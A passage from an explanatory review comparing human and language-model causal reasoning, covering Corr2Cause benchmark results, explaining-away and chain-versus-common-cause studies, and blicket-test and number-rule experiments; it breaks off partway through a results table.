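Scores on Corr2Cause rose sharply once developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, put instructions for the Peter–Clark algorithm, a standard procedure for this kind of deduction, into a single prompt. They also tried splitting the procedure into four prompts:

1. Start with a link between every pair of variables, and remove the link if the pair is independent under any condition.
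2. Find the common effects, as in the worked example.
3. Draw any other arrows that these common effects and the ban on loops force.
4. Check whether the claim holds however one draws the remaining arrows.

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, used two prompts instead. The model first writes down the causal structure in a fixed format, marking any arrows whose direction the evidence doesn't determine, and then uses this record to judge the claim.

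| F1 | Tested by | One prompt | Several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sun and colleagues | 39.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Sun and colleagues | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Sun and colleagues | 75.9 | 85.7 |
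| Gemma-4-31B | Sun and colleagues | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Sun and colleagues | 85.4 | 88.6 |

Some of the progress since GPT-4's score of 29.1 comes from better test conditions, because GPT-4 got no instructions and no chance to reason before answering. But GPT-5.4-mini and o3-mini scored 19 points apart on the same prompt, which explained the procedure, so the choice of model matters too.

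Rewording and renaming items now have little effect on scores. In a single run, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 on the original items with one prompt, 75.4 on reworded items and 72.3 on renamed ones. It was not fine-tuned on the benchmark, so it had less opportunity to learn shortcuts from it.

The remaining errors look more like losing track of the links than misunderstanding causes. In one example from Sun and colleagues, Qwen reasoned for 47,000 characters, wrongly dropped a link and missed a common effect. It got the item right when it wrote down the structure first. Analysing the problem in ordinary prose before a second prompt lowered the score from 73.0 to 67.6.

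Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model used the structure it had written down. They hid the original statements and replaced the model's structure with one that gave the claim the opposite answer. The model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases, compared with 2 of 192 when they only shuffled the entries. On 128 other items, accuracy rose from 93% to 97% when they gave the model the correct structure instead of its own. The whole gain came from six items for which the model had failed to produce a usable structure.

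Larger problems are still hard for a model that doesn't write the structure down first. In a pilot with one run of each method, Qwen3.5-27B scored 28.4 on 300 seven-variable items with a single prompt and 91.9 when it wrote the structure down.

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, are much more pessimistic, arguing that fine-tuning and prompting can't teach a model to distinguish causal structures whose descriptions are nearly identical. They report an unaided F1 of only 30.1 for Qwen3.5-122B. This is hard to reconcile with the 77.5 scored by a much smaller related model, although that model had the algorithm in its prompt. Their mathematical result covers a simplified kind of predictor, and it's doubtful that it applies to a model that reasons for thousands of words. Their main example is also mistaken. They say that a chain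 and a common cause produce identical statements but need opposite answers. In Corr2Cause, identical statements always have the same answer, because a claim has to hold in every structure that fits. In their extension to 24 variables, every correct answer is no, so a model that always answered no would score 100%.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published Corr2Cause scores for the strongest current models. The newest model with a result is a version of GPT-5.6, which Sun and colleagues ran with their two-prompt method. It got 91% of items right counting incomplete attempts as errors, and about 96% of the items it completed. GPT-6 passed 96% of the questions in *CausalDS*, but models analyse data with code in that benchmark. An ordinary program can also solve Corr2Cause, and Sun and colleagues used one to produce their correct structures. Corr2Cause is probably no longer very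 difficult for a model that can write and run such a program.

### Which way the models err

A low score shows that a model can't do the deduction, but it doesn't show whether the model says "yes, it causes" too readily, as people under a causal illusion do. Jin and colleagues published separate scores for each kind of claim, which make it possible to calculate how often two of the models said yes. The counts below come from the original test set, which had about twice as many items because it included some claims in two equivalent forms.

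| Claim | Items | True | GPT-3.5 said yes | GPT-4 said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One directly causes the other | 750 | 123 | 6 | 0 |
| One indirectly causes the other | 750 | 61 | 44 | 130 |
| They have a common cause or common effect | 746 | 158 | 484 | 649 |

GPT-4 rejected all 750 claims of direct causation, including the 123 that were true. It accepted 87% of the claims about common causes and common effects, most of them wrongly. This is close to the opposite of a causal illusion. A student who has memorised that correlation does not imply causation might answer similarly, suggesting a third variable whatever the evidence. If GPT-4 took this habit from human text, it may have learned it from textbook warnings about inferring causation from correlation, rather than from examples of people making that error. The wording of the claims could also explain the pattern, since "there exists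 at least one common cause" sounds weaker than "A directly causes B".

More recent models also tend to answer no too often, though not all of them do. With one prompt, DeepSeek-R1 answered yes about one and a half times as often as it should have, while o3-mini answered yes slightly too rarely. In one run, Qwen3.5-27B rejected 61 true claims and accepted 27 false ones. It answered yes to only 40 of the 300 items with seven variables, half of which were true. Some of those misses could be unfinished answers, because Sun and colleagues capped the length of the model's output. These later results don't separate "A causes B" from "A and B have a common cause", so it isn't clear whether the old pattern has survived.

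The closest thing to a human-like error comes from an older model, Llama-3.3-70B. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar examined about 100 items on which it had misjudged which variables were directly linked. A single statement of independence is enough to rule out a direct link, but Llama often ruled one out only when given several. The pairs it got right had 4.1 such statements on average, compared with 2.9 for the pairs it got wrong. It seems to have treated each statement as evidence to weigh against the correlation rather than as proof that there was no direct link.

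### The missing human baseline

None of these studies tested people, and nobody else seems to have tested them on Corr2Cause. Untrained people would probably do badly, since a typical item has five or six variables and a page of statements to keep in mind. A model's failure on Corr2Cause is therefore weak evidence that it reasons worse than people, and no evidence that it reasons like them.

Experiments on simpler tasks give some idea of what human errors might look like. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016), people tested a three-part device to work out how its parts affected one another. Their mean accuracy was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Their most common error was adding a direct link from A to C in a chain where A caused C only through B. Of 111 people, 17 did this the first time they saw the chain and 11 did it the second time. Llama may have made a similar mistake when it kept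 links that the statements ruled out, but the two tasks are too different to say that the errors are the same.

People who can only observe may be more careful. In *Cause-effect perception in an object place task* (2025), participants watched how several properties of objects varied and then drew links between them. None would say which property was the cause, because they thought they needed more data. About 24% drew a false link after two sessions, and under 5% did after the last one. Corr2Cause also allows no experiments, whereas people are often fairly efficient at choosing experiments that reveal a causal structure, according to research reviewed in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*.

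A small, inexpensive study could provide a useful human baseline. People and models would answer the same three-variable items, some written with letters and some as short stories, with equal numbers of true and false claims. This balance matters because always answering no gets 87 of the 90 existing three-variable items right. The most revealing item would be a chain in which A and C are correlated but become independent once B is held fixed. Anyone who says that A directly causes C has mistaken a correlation for a direct cause, and a model that did this about as often as people would be making a recognisably human error.

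## Judging two possible causes of one effect

Nobody knows how well people would do on Corr2Cause, but researchers have given an older psychology task to both people and more than twenty language models. The task concerns a collider, in which two independent causes share an effect. In one version, participants read that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. They then learn one or two facts about a society and rate how likely another fact is, from 0 to 100.

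The task tests what people or models conclude once they are told what causes what, not whether they can learn causes from data.

### The correct answers

The task gives no probabilities, so the ones below are assumed. Suppose that half of all societies are highly urban, half have low interest in religion, and the two traits are unrelated. Each trait has a causal power of 0.8, meaning that it produces high mobility in 80% of the societies that have the trait and would otherwise lack high mobility. Other causes produce high mobility in 10% of societies.

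A society with neither trait then has a 10% chance of high mobility. Urbanisation adds 80% of the remaining 90%, which makes 82%. Low interest in religion adds 80% of the remaining 18%, which makes 96.4%. Out of 1,000 societies, the numbers are:

| Highly urban | Low interest in religion | Societies | With high mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 241 |
| Yes | No | 250 | 205 |
| No | Yes | 250 | 205 |
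| No | No | 250 | 25 |

Of the 676 societies with high mobility, 446 (66%) are urban. If we learn that one of these societies also has low interest in religion, the chance that it is urban falls to 241 in 446 (54%), because we already have an explanation for its mobility. If we learn instead that its interest in religion is normal, the chance rises to 205 in 230 (89%), because something else has to explain the mobility. The usual measure of explaining away is the gap between these two chances, here 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35.

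If we don't know whether a society has high mobility, the chance that it is urban is 50%, whatever its interest in religion. Someone whose estimate changes with the society's interest in religion commits a Markov violation, named after the rule that determines which variables in a causal structure are independent.

### People link the two causes

People get both questions wrong. The model tests reuse a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Rehder and Waldmann, in which 48 New York University students read such descriptions. The students' explaining-away gap was only about 0.09. They also thought that one cause was more likely when the other was present. A single tendency could produce both errors, because someone who feels that the two causes go together will treat the presence of one as evidence for the other, whether or not the effect has occurred.

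A gap of 0.09 is not necessarily too small, though, because the students had to guess the base rates and causal powers, and the correct gap depends heavily on those guesses. The table keeps both base rates at 50%.

| Effect's rate without either cause | Causal power of each | Chance of one cause if the other is absent | If unknown | If present | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 67% | 50% | 0.50 |
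| 10% | 0.8 | 89% | 66% | 54% | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 64% | 58% | 55% | 0.09 |

A student who thought that the two causes were weak, and that high mobility often had other causes, would be right to judge one cause only 0.09 less probable when the other was present and mobility was high.

Experiments where people learn the probabilities from examples provide better evidence of an error. Derringer and Rottman (2018), in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, recruited 230 people online and showed them imaginary microbes with three features each, one microbe at a time. Nobody told participants how the features were related. In one set of 55 microbes, the correct answers were 0.82 with the other cause absent and 0.47 with it present. People's average answers were 0.62 and 0.53, a gap of 0.09 instead of 0.35.

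Some of the shortfall comes from general caution. On simpler questions about the same microbes, people's answers were only about half as far from 50% as they should have been. A reasoner that cautious would still show a gap of about 0.17, half the correct one, and people explained away less than that. In another set of microbes, where both causes were rare, people's answers rose from 0.55 with the other cause absent to 0.66 with it present, when they should have fallen from 0.63 to 0.17. But the correct answer of 0.17 is based on just six microbes, which participants could easily have forgotten.

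Derringer and Rottman also point out that Rehder and Waldmann's participants were most accurate when they learned only from examples. The language models are compared with students who read only a description, so the human baseline doesn't show people at their most accurate.

Unmentioned causes of mobility can justify weak explaining away but not a Markov violation, because they don't connect urbanisation with religion. A factor that influences both, such as national wealth, would connect them. Ambuehl and colleagues discuss the view that people sensibly assume unmentioned causes of this kind. The students might also have used what they already knew, since cities are often less religious than the countryside. However, Rehder and Waldmann varied which levels of the traits were paired in the descriptions, and this made no significant difference to the answers.

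### The first four models

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They told the models to answer with only a number and set the temperature to 0.

GPT-3.5 made the same Markov violation as people, but more severely. This is weak evidence of a shared error, because most of its other answers made little sense. For example, it judged the causes 40% to 90% likely even when the effect was absent. The other three models correctly gave about the same answer, near 50%, whether the other cause was present or absent.

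These three were less reliable at explaining away. The estimated likelihood of one cause should fall when the other is known to be present and rise when the other is known to be absent. Gemini's estimate fell when the other cause was present but rose by less than 2 points when it was absent. GPT-4o's and Claude's estimates rose a lot when the other cause was absent, but when it was present, GPT-4o's fell only slightly and Claude's rose. *QUITE* (2024), a benchmark of probability questions with known answers, also found that the models of that time failed at explaining away, even with a chain of thought.

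The researchers then tried to identify the process behind the answers, using a theory of human reasoning called the mutation sampler. In this theory, people imagine a case in which everything is present or everything is absent, then repeatedly consider changing one thing at a time, and answer from the cases they have imagined. Their answers are correct if they consider enough changes, but if they consider only a few, the imagined cases stay close to the starting point, where the two causes always match, which leads to both human errors.

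The theory fitted the students' answers best with fewer than four changes. For the three better models, the best fit needed 26 to 44 changes. After that many, the starting case hardly matters, and the theory fitted their answers no better than one without this source of error. This suggests people's errors come partly from stopping early, a limit these models don't seem to share on a problem this small.

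### More models and harder prompts

*Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), the same study as *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Each model made the same 11 judgments as the 48 students, in eight conditions. The variables had either meaningful names or random ones such as "u8jzPde0Ig". The prompt either contained only the task or also included irrelevant text, such as a definition of interest rates or dummy Latin. The model either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first.

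Most models showed neither human error. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a workshop paper from the same project, gives exact counts for the prompts with meaningful names. Of 30 models, 27 explained away to some degree, and 24 did so more than people did. Eight committed Markov violations when they answered directly. The 30 include several versions of GPT-5 that differ only in settings such as how long the model reasons, so the sample is less varied than 30 separate models would be.

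The exceptions include small or older models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which failed to explain away when they answered directly. A chain of thought helped both. But GPT-4o and o3-mini, which already explained away strongly, did so slightly less with a chain of thought, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations got worse.

Irrelevant text made many models explain away less and commit more Markov violations, though they still committed fewer violations than people. A chain of thought largely restored their explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly the same way in all eight conditions, including those with random names, so it can't have been relying on facts about cities or religion. No people took the task with irrelevant text or random names. The irrelevant text might have distracted them too, which would make the comparison unfair to the models.

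The project also measured how closely each model's answers resembled people's, using a correlation that compares only the order of the answers from lowest to highest. The best models reached about 0.85, even though they lacked both human errors. Most of the 11 judgments have an obvious order that people and models agree on, since an effect is more likely when more of its causes are present. A high correlation with human answers is therefore poor evidence that a model has human biases.

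### Nearly sufficient causes

To find out what the models were assuming, the researchers fitted the formula behind the worked example to each model's answers. It is called a noisy-OR, because either cause can produce the effect but neither always does:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

The term b is the effect's rate when neither stated cause is present, often called the leak, and m₁ and m₂ are the two causal powers. C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula multiplies the chances that each source fails to produce the effect, then subtracts the product from 1. With b = 0.1 and one cause present with power 0.8, it gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, as before.

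A computer searches for the values of b, m₁, m₂ and the causes' base rate that best reproduce the 11 answers. Four adjustable numbers can fit 11 answers fairly well by chance, so the researchers also fitted the formula to ten answers at a time and predicted the eleventh. According to Dettki, these predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in people's answers, and for the typical model, 93% when it answered directly and 94% when it used a chain of thought.

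The models that explained away strongly and had no Markov violations had leaks of 0 to 0.1 and causal powers of 0.75 to 0.99. They treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient for the effect and as almost its only causes. Models with weak explaining away or Markov violations had leaks of 0.15 to 0.62 and causal powers of 0.25 to 0.82.

Dettki and colleagues summarise this as the average causal power minus the leak, which measures how strictly a reasoner sticks to the stated causes. This measure is 1, 0.7 and 0.1 for the three rows of the earlier table of assumptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1, and most models scored higher than people. A few scored lower than people when they answered directly, but a chain of thought raised their scores to about the human level or slightly above.

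People therefore seem to allow more for causes that nobody mentioned. This can explain only part of their weak explaining away. The four-model study fitted a similar formula to each student's answers, and the average fitted values imply a gap of about 0.18, twice the gap in the students' answers. This comparison is rough, because averages across students can mislead, but it agrees with the microbe experiment. The noisy-OR can't produce Markov violations, because it assumes that the causes are independent.

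The answer format might also have made the students look more cautious. They used a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. The students' average answers covered a range of 66 points, compared with 95 for GPT-4o. Stretching the students' answers to GPT-4o's range would increase their gap only from 0.09 to about 0.13, so the slider accounts for at most a small part of the difference.

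### When the list of causes is incomplete

Dettki and colleagues warn that following the stated rule so closely may fail in real situations, where uncertainty is unavoidable. The earlier table of assumptions shows how. The gap grows from 0.09 in the bottom row to 0.50 in the top row, mostly because of cases where the other cause is absent. Belief in the remaining cause rises from 64% to 100% in those cases, while belief in a cause when the other is present falls only from 55% to 50%. A model can therefore score high on explaining away mainly by being very sure of the only listed cause left.

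Suppose a medical guideline lists two causes of a rash, and a doctor has ruled one out. A model that treats the list as complete will give the other a probability of 100%. If unlisted causes are as common as in the bottom row, the model will be wrong in more than a third of such cases. A person who explains away too little would do better, even without a good reason for their doubts.

The experiments didn't test how much this matters in practice, so that remains unclear. The prompts never said whether to consider unmentioned causes, and some of the wording suggested not to. One prompt told the model to "Assume you live in a world that works like this". *Are LLMs Biased Like Us?*, a poster on the project by Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), shows that prompts also gave a reason for each causal link, such as that big cities provide opportunities. It is fair to read such a prompt as a complete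 description. People read much the same description and still judged more cautiously, but they may be more used to descriptions that leave things out.

A simple experiment would be to add a sentence saying that 40% of societies have high mobility without either cause, and that each cause works only half the time. If a model's answer for the remaining cause dropped to about 64%, its strictness would come from how it interpreted the prompt, which users could correct. If the answer stayed near 100%, the problem would be more serious. Okumura's business scenarios give some reason to expect the models to adjust, since the models there could name confounders when asked to reconsider but seldom did so unprompted. The scenarios also suggest that many users would never add the extra sentence.

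### A middle cause and a common cause

An earlier experiment, which used chains and common causes instead of colliders, found a human-like bias in models. In *Chain Versus Common Cause* (2024), Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues asked people how likely it was that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. Some had read about a chain, in which high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation. Others had read that loan defaults were a common cause of two separate effects, one of them inflation. A third group had read only that loan defaults lead to inflation. Everyone also judged two other scenarios, one about aliens.

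The researchers hold that the answer should be the same in all three cases, because once loan defaults have happened, inflation depends on them and not on what caused them or what else they cause. But on a 100-point scale, the 323 participants rated the link about 9 points higher in the chain than in the common cause structure, and about 7 points higher than when it stood alone. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people see the middle of a chain as part of a mechanism and therefore as more dependable.

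The evidence for this human bias is fairly weak. Both differences were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.01, but the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference. These were 0.71 and 0.86, which slightly favour no difference because they are just below 1. Even a real difference might not be an error, because participants never learned how strong the link was and may have used the surrounding story as a clue.

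GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, answered the same questions 100 times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Averaged across models and temperatures, their ratings of the link were 67.6 in the chain, 64.9 in the common cause structure and 55.1 on its own. They consistently rated the link higher in the chain than in the common cause structure, but the difference was only about a third as large as it was for people. They also rated the link nearly 10 points higher in the common cause structure than on its own, whereas people rated these two about equally. So the models may mostly have been giving higher ratings to any link that came with a longer story.

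The models' resemblance to people also depended on temperature. GPT-4 showed no difference between the chain and the common cause at temperature 0, and the models were closest to people between 1 and 1.9. A difference that appears only at higher temperatures could still reflect a real preference. If GPT-4's most probable answer is 70 in both cases, it will always give 70 at temperature 0, even if its next most probable answer is 80 for the chain and 60 for the common cause. At a higher temperature, it sometimes gives these other answers, so the averages differ.

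However, part of the increase could be noise. Keshmirian and colleagues measured the difference by how far one would have to move the answers in one set to turn it into the other. This distance grows as answers become more scattered, even when there is no preference. With a standard deviation of 20, about what the models had overall, two sets of 100 answers from the same source would typically be 3 or 4 points apart. The averages show some preference for chains, but the distances exaggerate how quickly it grew with temperature.

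Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people can't have learned the bias only by acting on the world, because models trained on text show it too. Dettki and colleagues, by contrast, stress that most models lack the human errors on colliders despite being trained largely on human text. The results conflict much less than these general claims do. The first study had models judge how strong a link was, and the second had them infer what follows from stated links, so a model could have one bias without the other. The collider studies also used a temperature of 0, the setting at which GPT-4 showed no preference for chains.

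The chain study also used older models, all from 2023 or earlier, while the collider studies include models as recent as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking recent models each question from both sets 100 times at a temperature of 1 would show whether the difference in results comes from the task, the temperature or the age of the models. It would also reveal any weak tendency to link the two causes of a collider, which recording only the most probable answer could hide.

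## Finding which objects switch on a machine

The psychologists Gopnik and Sobel devised the blicket test for young children. Unlike in the tasks so far, the learner can often gather evidence instead of only being given it. Some of the objects are "blickets", a made-up word, and these switch on a machine when placed on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough, while under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on the machine together. The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and, in most recent versions, which rule applies.

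The learner decides which objects go on the machine, so there is no confounder, whereas an agent experimenting on a realistic system would often face one. A wrong answer therefore usually means that the learner expected a certain kind of rule too strongly or chose tests that could not settle the question. It does not mean that the learner misread a correlation.

### Thirty-two possible machines

Each of four objects may or may not be a blicket, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets. With two possible rules for each set, there are 32 hypotheses. For N objects there are 2^(N+1) hypotheses, so eight objects give 512.

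Suppose the learner puts object 1 on the machine by itself and it switches on. Eight of the 16 OR hypotheses count object 1 as a blicket and so predicted this. Only one AND hypothesis did, the one in which object 1 is the sole blicket. Nine hypotheses survive, and the test has eliminated 23. If the machine had stayed off, the other 23 would have survived. (This assumes that a machine with no blickets never switches on.)

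If k of n equally likely hypotheses predict that the machine will switch on, a test eliminates 2k(n − k)/n of them on average. For a single object, k is 9 and the average is about 13. For a pair of objects, 12 OR hypotheses and 3 AND hypotheses predict "on", so k is 15 and the average is about 16. Testing a pair first is therefore best, although most people would probably start with one object.

That habit makes AND rules slower to find. Suppose that objects 1 and 2 are the blickets, and the learner makes four tests.

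| Four tests | Hypotheses left if the rule is OR | Hypotheses left if the rule is AND |
|---|---|---|
| Each object alone | 1 | 11, or there are no blickets |
| All the objects except one, leaving out each in turn | 11 | 1 |

An OR machine turns on when any blicket is present, whereas an AND machine turns on only when all of them are. A learner can find an OR machine's blickets by testing each object alone, and an AND machine's by starting with all the objects and leaving out one at a time. Because of this symmetry, the two rules would be about equally hard for a learner who could test any combination and always picked the most informative one.

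### Children, adults and an unusual machine

Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, found that young children learn AND rules more readily than adults. In their second experiment, an experimenter demonstrated a machine that only one particular pair of objects together could switch on. Participants then saw the machine with three new objects, D, E and F. D did nothing by itself on three tries, and E did nothing on one try, but D and F together switched the machine on. Participants never saw F tested alone. F is the only blicket if one object is enough, but D is also a blicket if the machine needs two.

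After seeing the AND machine, 92% of the 25 children, aged four to six, called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the 28 undergraduates. Among participants who had first seen an OR machine, 32% of children and 11% of undergraduates did so. When the experimenter asked those who had seen the AND machine which objects would switch it on, 21 of the 25 children chose more than one object, but 18 of the 28 adults chose just one. So the adults weren't merely using the word "blicket" differently.

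The demonstration had ruled out a reliable OR machine, since no object worked alone. Adults could keep believing in an OR rule only by supposing that the machine sometimes failed or that the new objects worked differently. Lucas and colleagues argue that adults expect one cause to be enough because they have seen many devices and illnesses for which it is, so they need more evidence before they accept another rule. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, children also initially consider combinations less likely, so they seem to differ from adults mainly in how easily they change their minds. The same article reports the same pattern among low-income families in Peru.

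### Language models at the machine

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the test into a text game with four or eight objects. A model types commands to put objects on the machine or take them off, and the game shows whether the light is on after each command. The model then labels each object as a blicket or not. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

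The models were reliable on OR rules and much weaker on AND rules. This gap appeared across model families, sizes and prompt styles, including chain of thought, and performance fell further as the task became more complex. Poor exploration was only part of the problem, since most models still did worse on AND rules when the researchers gave them ideal data instead of the data the models had collected.

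GX-Chen and colleagues also gave the models a written version of Lucas and colleagues' demonstration. The models answered more like the adults than the children. The researchers suggest that models may have inherited this habit of reasoning from their training data.

Their remedy assumes that the models expect OR rules too strongly, and it works by weakening that expectation:

1. Ask the model for possible explanations of how the machine works, again and again, and discard any repeats.
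2. Give every explanation on the list the same weight, however often the model proposed it.
3. Tell the model to choose actions that will eliminate as many explanations as possible.
4. Cross off the explanations that the results contradict, and return to step 3.

Suppose a model proposes an OR rule nine times out of ten. With four objects there are only 16 OR hypotheses, so a list of 20 different hypotheses must include at least four AND hypotheses. With eight objects there are 256 OR hypotheses, so the list could be all OR, but discarding repeats still gives hypotheses the model rarely proposes more weight than they had in its original proposals.

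In tests with eight objects, longer lists led to better exploration and better answers, and models no longer did worse on AND rules. This is fairly good evidence that the models could handle an AND rule once they were considering one. But the method also gives the model a written record of what it has ruled out, which might help even a model with no preference between the rules. Running the method with a list that kept the model's original preferences would show how much the record helps on its own.

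GX-Chen and colleagues also count it as a success that GPT-4o's amount of exploration now differed less between the rules, as a curious child's would. They base this comparison on *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), in which children made an average of 12.45 moves with AND machines and 12.39 with OR machines. But equal exploration isn't obviously better, because a learner who has tried each object alone and seen nothing happen has good reason to keep going.

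### When adults run their own tests

The adults in the older experiments only watched. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults could test any combination of four objects and stop when they liked. Half had an AND machine and half had an OR machine. Six language models did the same task 24 times with each rule. The table shows how often they identified both the rule and the exact set of blickets.

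| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

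GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues stress that it remained below the "top" humans on AND rules, but they chose those people for their perfect answers. The models' percentages are less certain than 24 independent attempts would make them. Each model saw six arrangements of blickets four times each at a temperature of 0, so the repeats may have been nearly identical.

Adults still found AND rules harder, but a preference for OR rules explains only some of their failures. Of the 17 adults who failed with the AND machine, nine chose the OR rule. The other eight correctly said that the machine needed all the blickets together but picked the wrong objects.

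Stopping too soon probably matters as much. Adults with the AND machine made 9.6 tests on average, and those who solved it made 11.2, so those who failed must have made only about six. That is roughly as many as adults with the OR machine made. Those who failed may have stopped after a number of tests that would usually be enough.

Another 102 adults each watched a recording of somebody else's tests. They saw the same evidence as the active group, who had chosen the tests, but with the AND machine only 45% identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the active group. They also chose the AND rule less often (69% compared with 82%), although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Evidence seems to be more useful to someone who chose the test and had a question in mind.

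A third group, of 102 people, proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests. Only 12% of those with the AND machine identified the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests isn't enough and that learners need to see the results of their own tests. That may be so, but people could also have been confused by results that didn't answer their own questions, so the low score doesn't show that planning is useless.

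These results weaken the claim that adults and language models share a bias against AND rules. Adults do favour OR rules when they watch a short, ambiguous demonstration. But when they can run their own tests and then choose between two rules described to them, more than four in five correctly choose the AND rule. Their preference looks like a starting assumption that good evidence can overturn. Most of the models in the table could also run tests, yet their gap was much larger than the adults', while GPT-5's was smaller. The models therefore don't share a single pattern that could match the human one.

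### Tests that can only agree

A learner can also go wrong by choosing tests that are unlikely to disprove its guess, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. In the classic demonstration, Wason told 29 people in 1960 that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was "increasing numbers", but many people guessed something narrower and kept proposing numbers that fitted their guess. Only six were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found it.

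Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted this game for language models, with up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. In one example, the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even and the first clue is 12, −36, −36. A model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. Trying 2, 4, 6, which breaks the guessed rule, would also have got a "yes" and shown that the guess was wrong.

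The researchers tested eight models in eleven set-ups, running three of the models both with and without reasoning before each turn. In every set-up, the models proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that did not. The researchers also tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. With one, the model had to pick a feature of the last example and try its opposite. With the other, it had to find two rules at once, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that did not.

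| Average success | Plain prompt | Try the opposite | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, covers only the set-ups with reasoning. Without reasoning, looking for two rules made the models worse.

Models were more successful in set-ups and with prompts where they tested against their own guesses more often. But this habit can't be the main reason that some models do better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved more problems (41% instead of 33%), even though it ran far fewer tests that went against its guess. It ran 0.14 such tests for every test that fitted its guess, down from 0.50.

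A control experiment also suggests that much of the difficulty is in thinking of the right rule. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen models a list of candidate rules and told them all were equally likely. Telling the models to try the opposite roughly doubled the ratio of tests that went against their guess to tests that fit it, but their average success rate rose only from 75% to 79%. These games allowed only four tests, which may have limited the benefit.

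Testing examples that fit a guess isn't always a mistake either, because it can refute a guess that is too broad. If the rule is "all cube numbers" and the guess is "all positive numbers", then 2, 3, 5 fits the guess but gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this old objection from the psychologists Klayman and Ha, and say that their hidden rules are generally broad, but the test set did include cubes and primes.

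Fine-tuning can make the better habit last without a special prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on the tests it had chosen when told to try the opposite. With an ordinary prompt, its success then rose from 41% to 64% in the number game and from 57% to 77% in a version of the blicket test that it had not trained on. The special prompt alone did better on that blicket test, at 86%. The smaller Qwen3-8B barely improved on the blicket test after similar training. The blicket results combine AND rules, OR rules and machines that need exactly one blicket, so they don't show whether the training reduced the preference for OR rules.

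### A model without the gap

In 2022, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* described an AND machine and an OR machine to language models and asked which of them a new machine resembled. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not work out the causal structure, according to Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*. In their own study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every ordinary AND and OR machine right, even without scaffolding, the extra software that the study set out to test. The instructions named both rules and allowed 50 moves with three objects or 75 with five, so the model knew that AND was possible and had plenty of moves.

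Because the ordinary machines were too easy, Alderete and colleagues made the rule change without warning after the agent had switched the machine on a few times. In the hardest version, the AND rule changed from two objects to three different ones out of five. They compared Claude alone, Claude with a four-stage plan (test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, verify), and Claude with the plan and monitors that could alert it to a change. Each setup made 50 attempts.

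| | Correct in all attempts | Correct after seeing a result under the new rule | Stopped just as the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 35 of 50 (70%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 7 of 50 |
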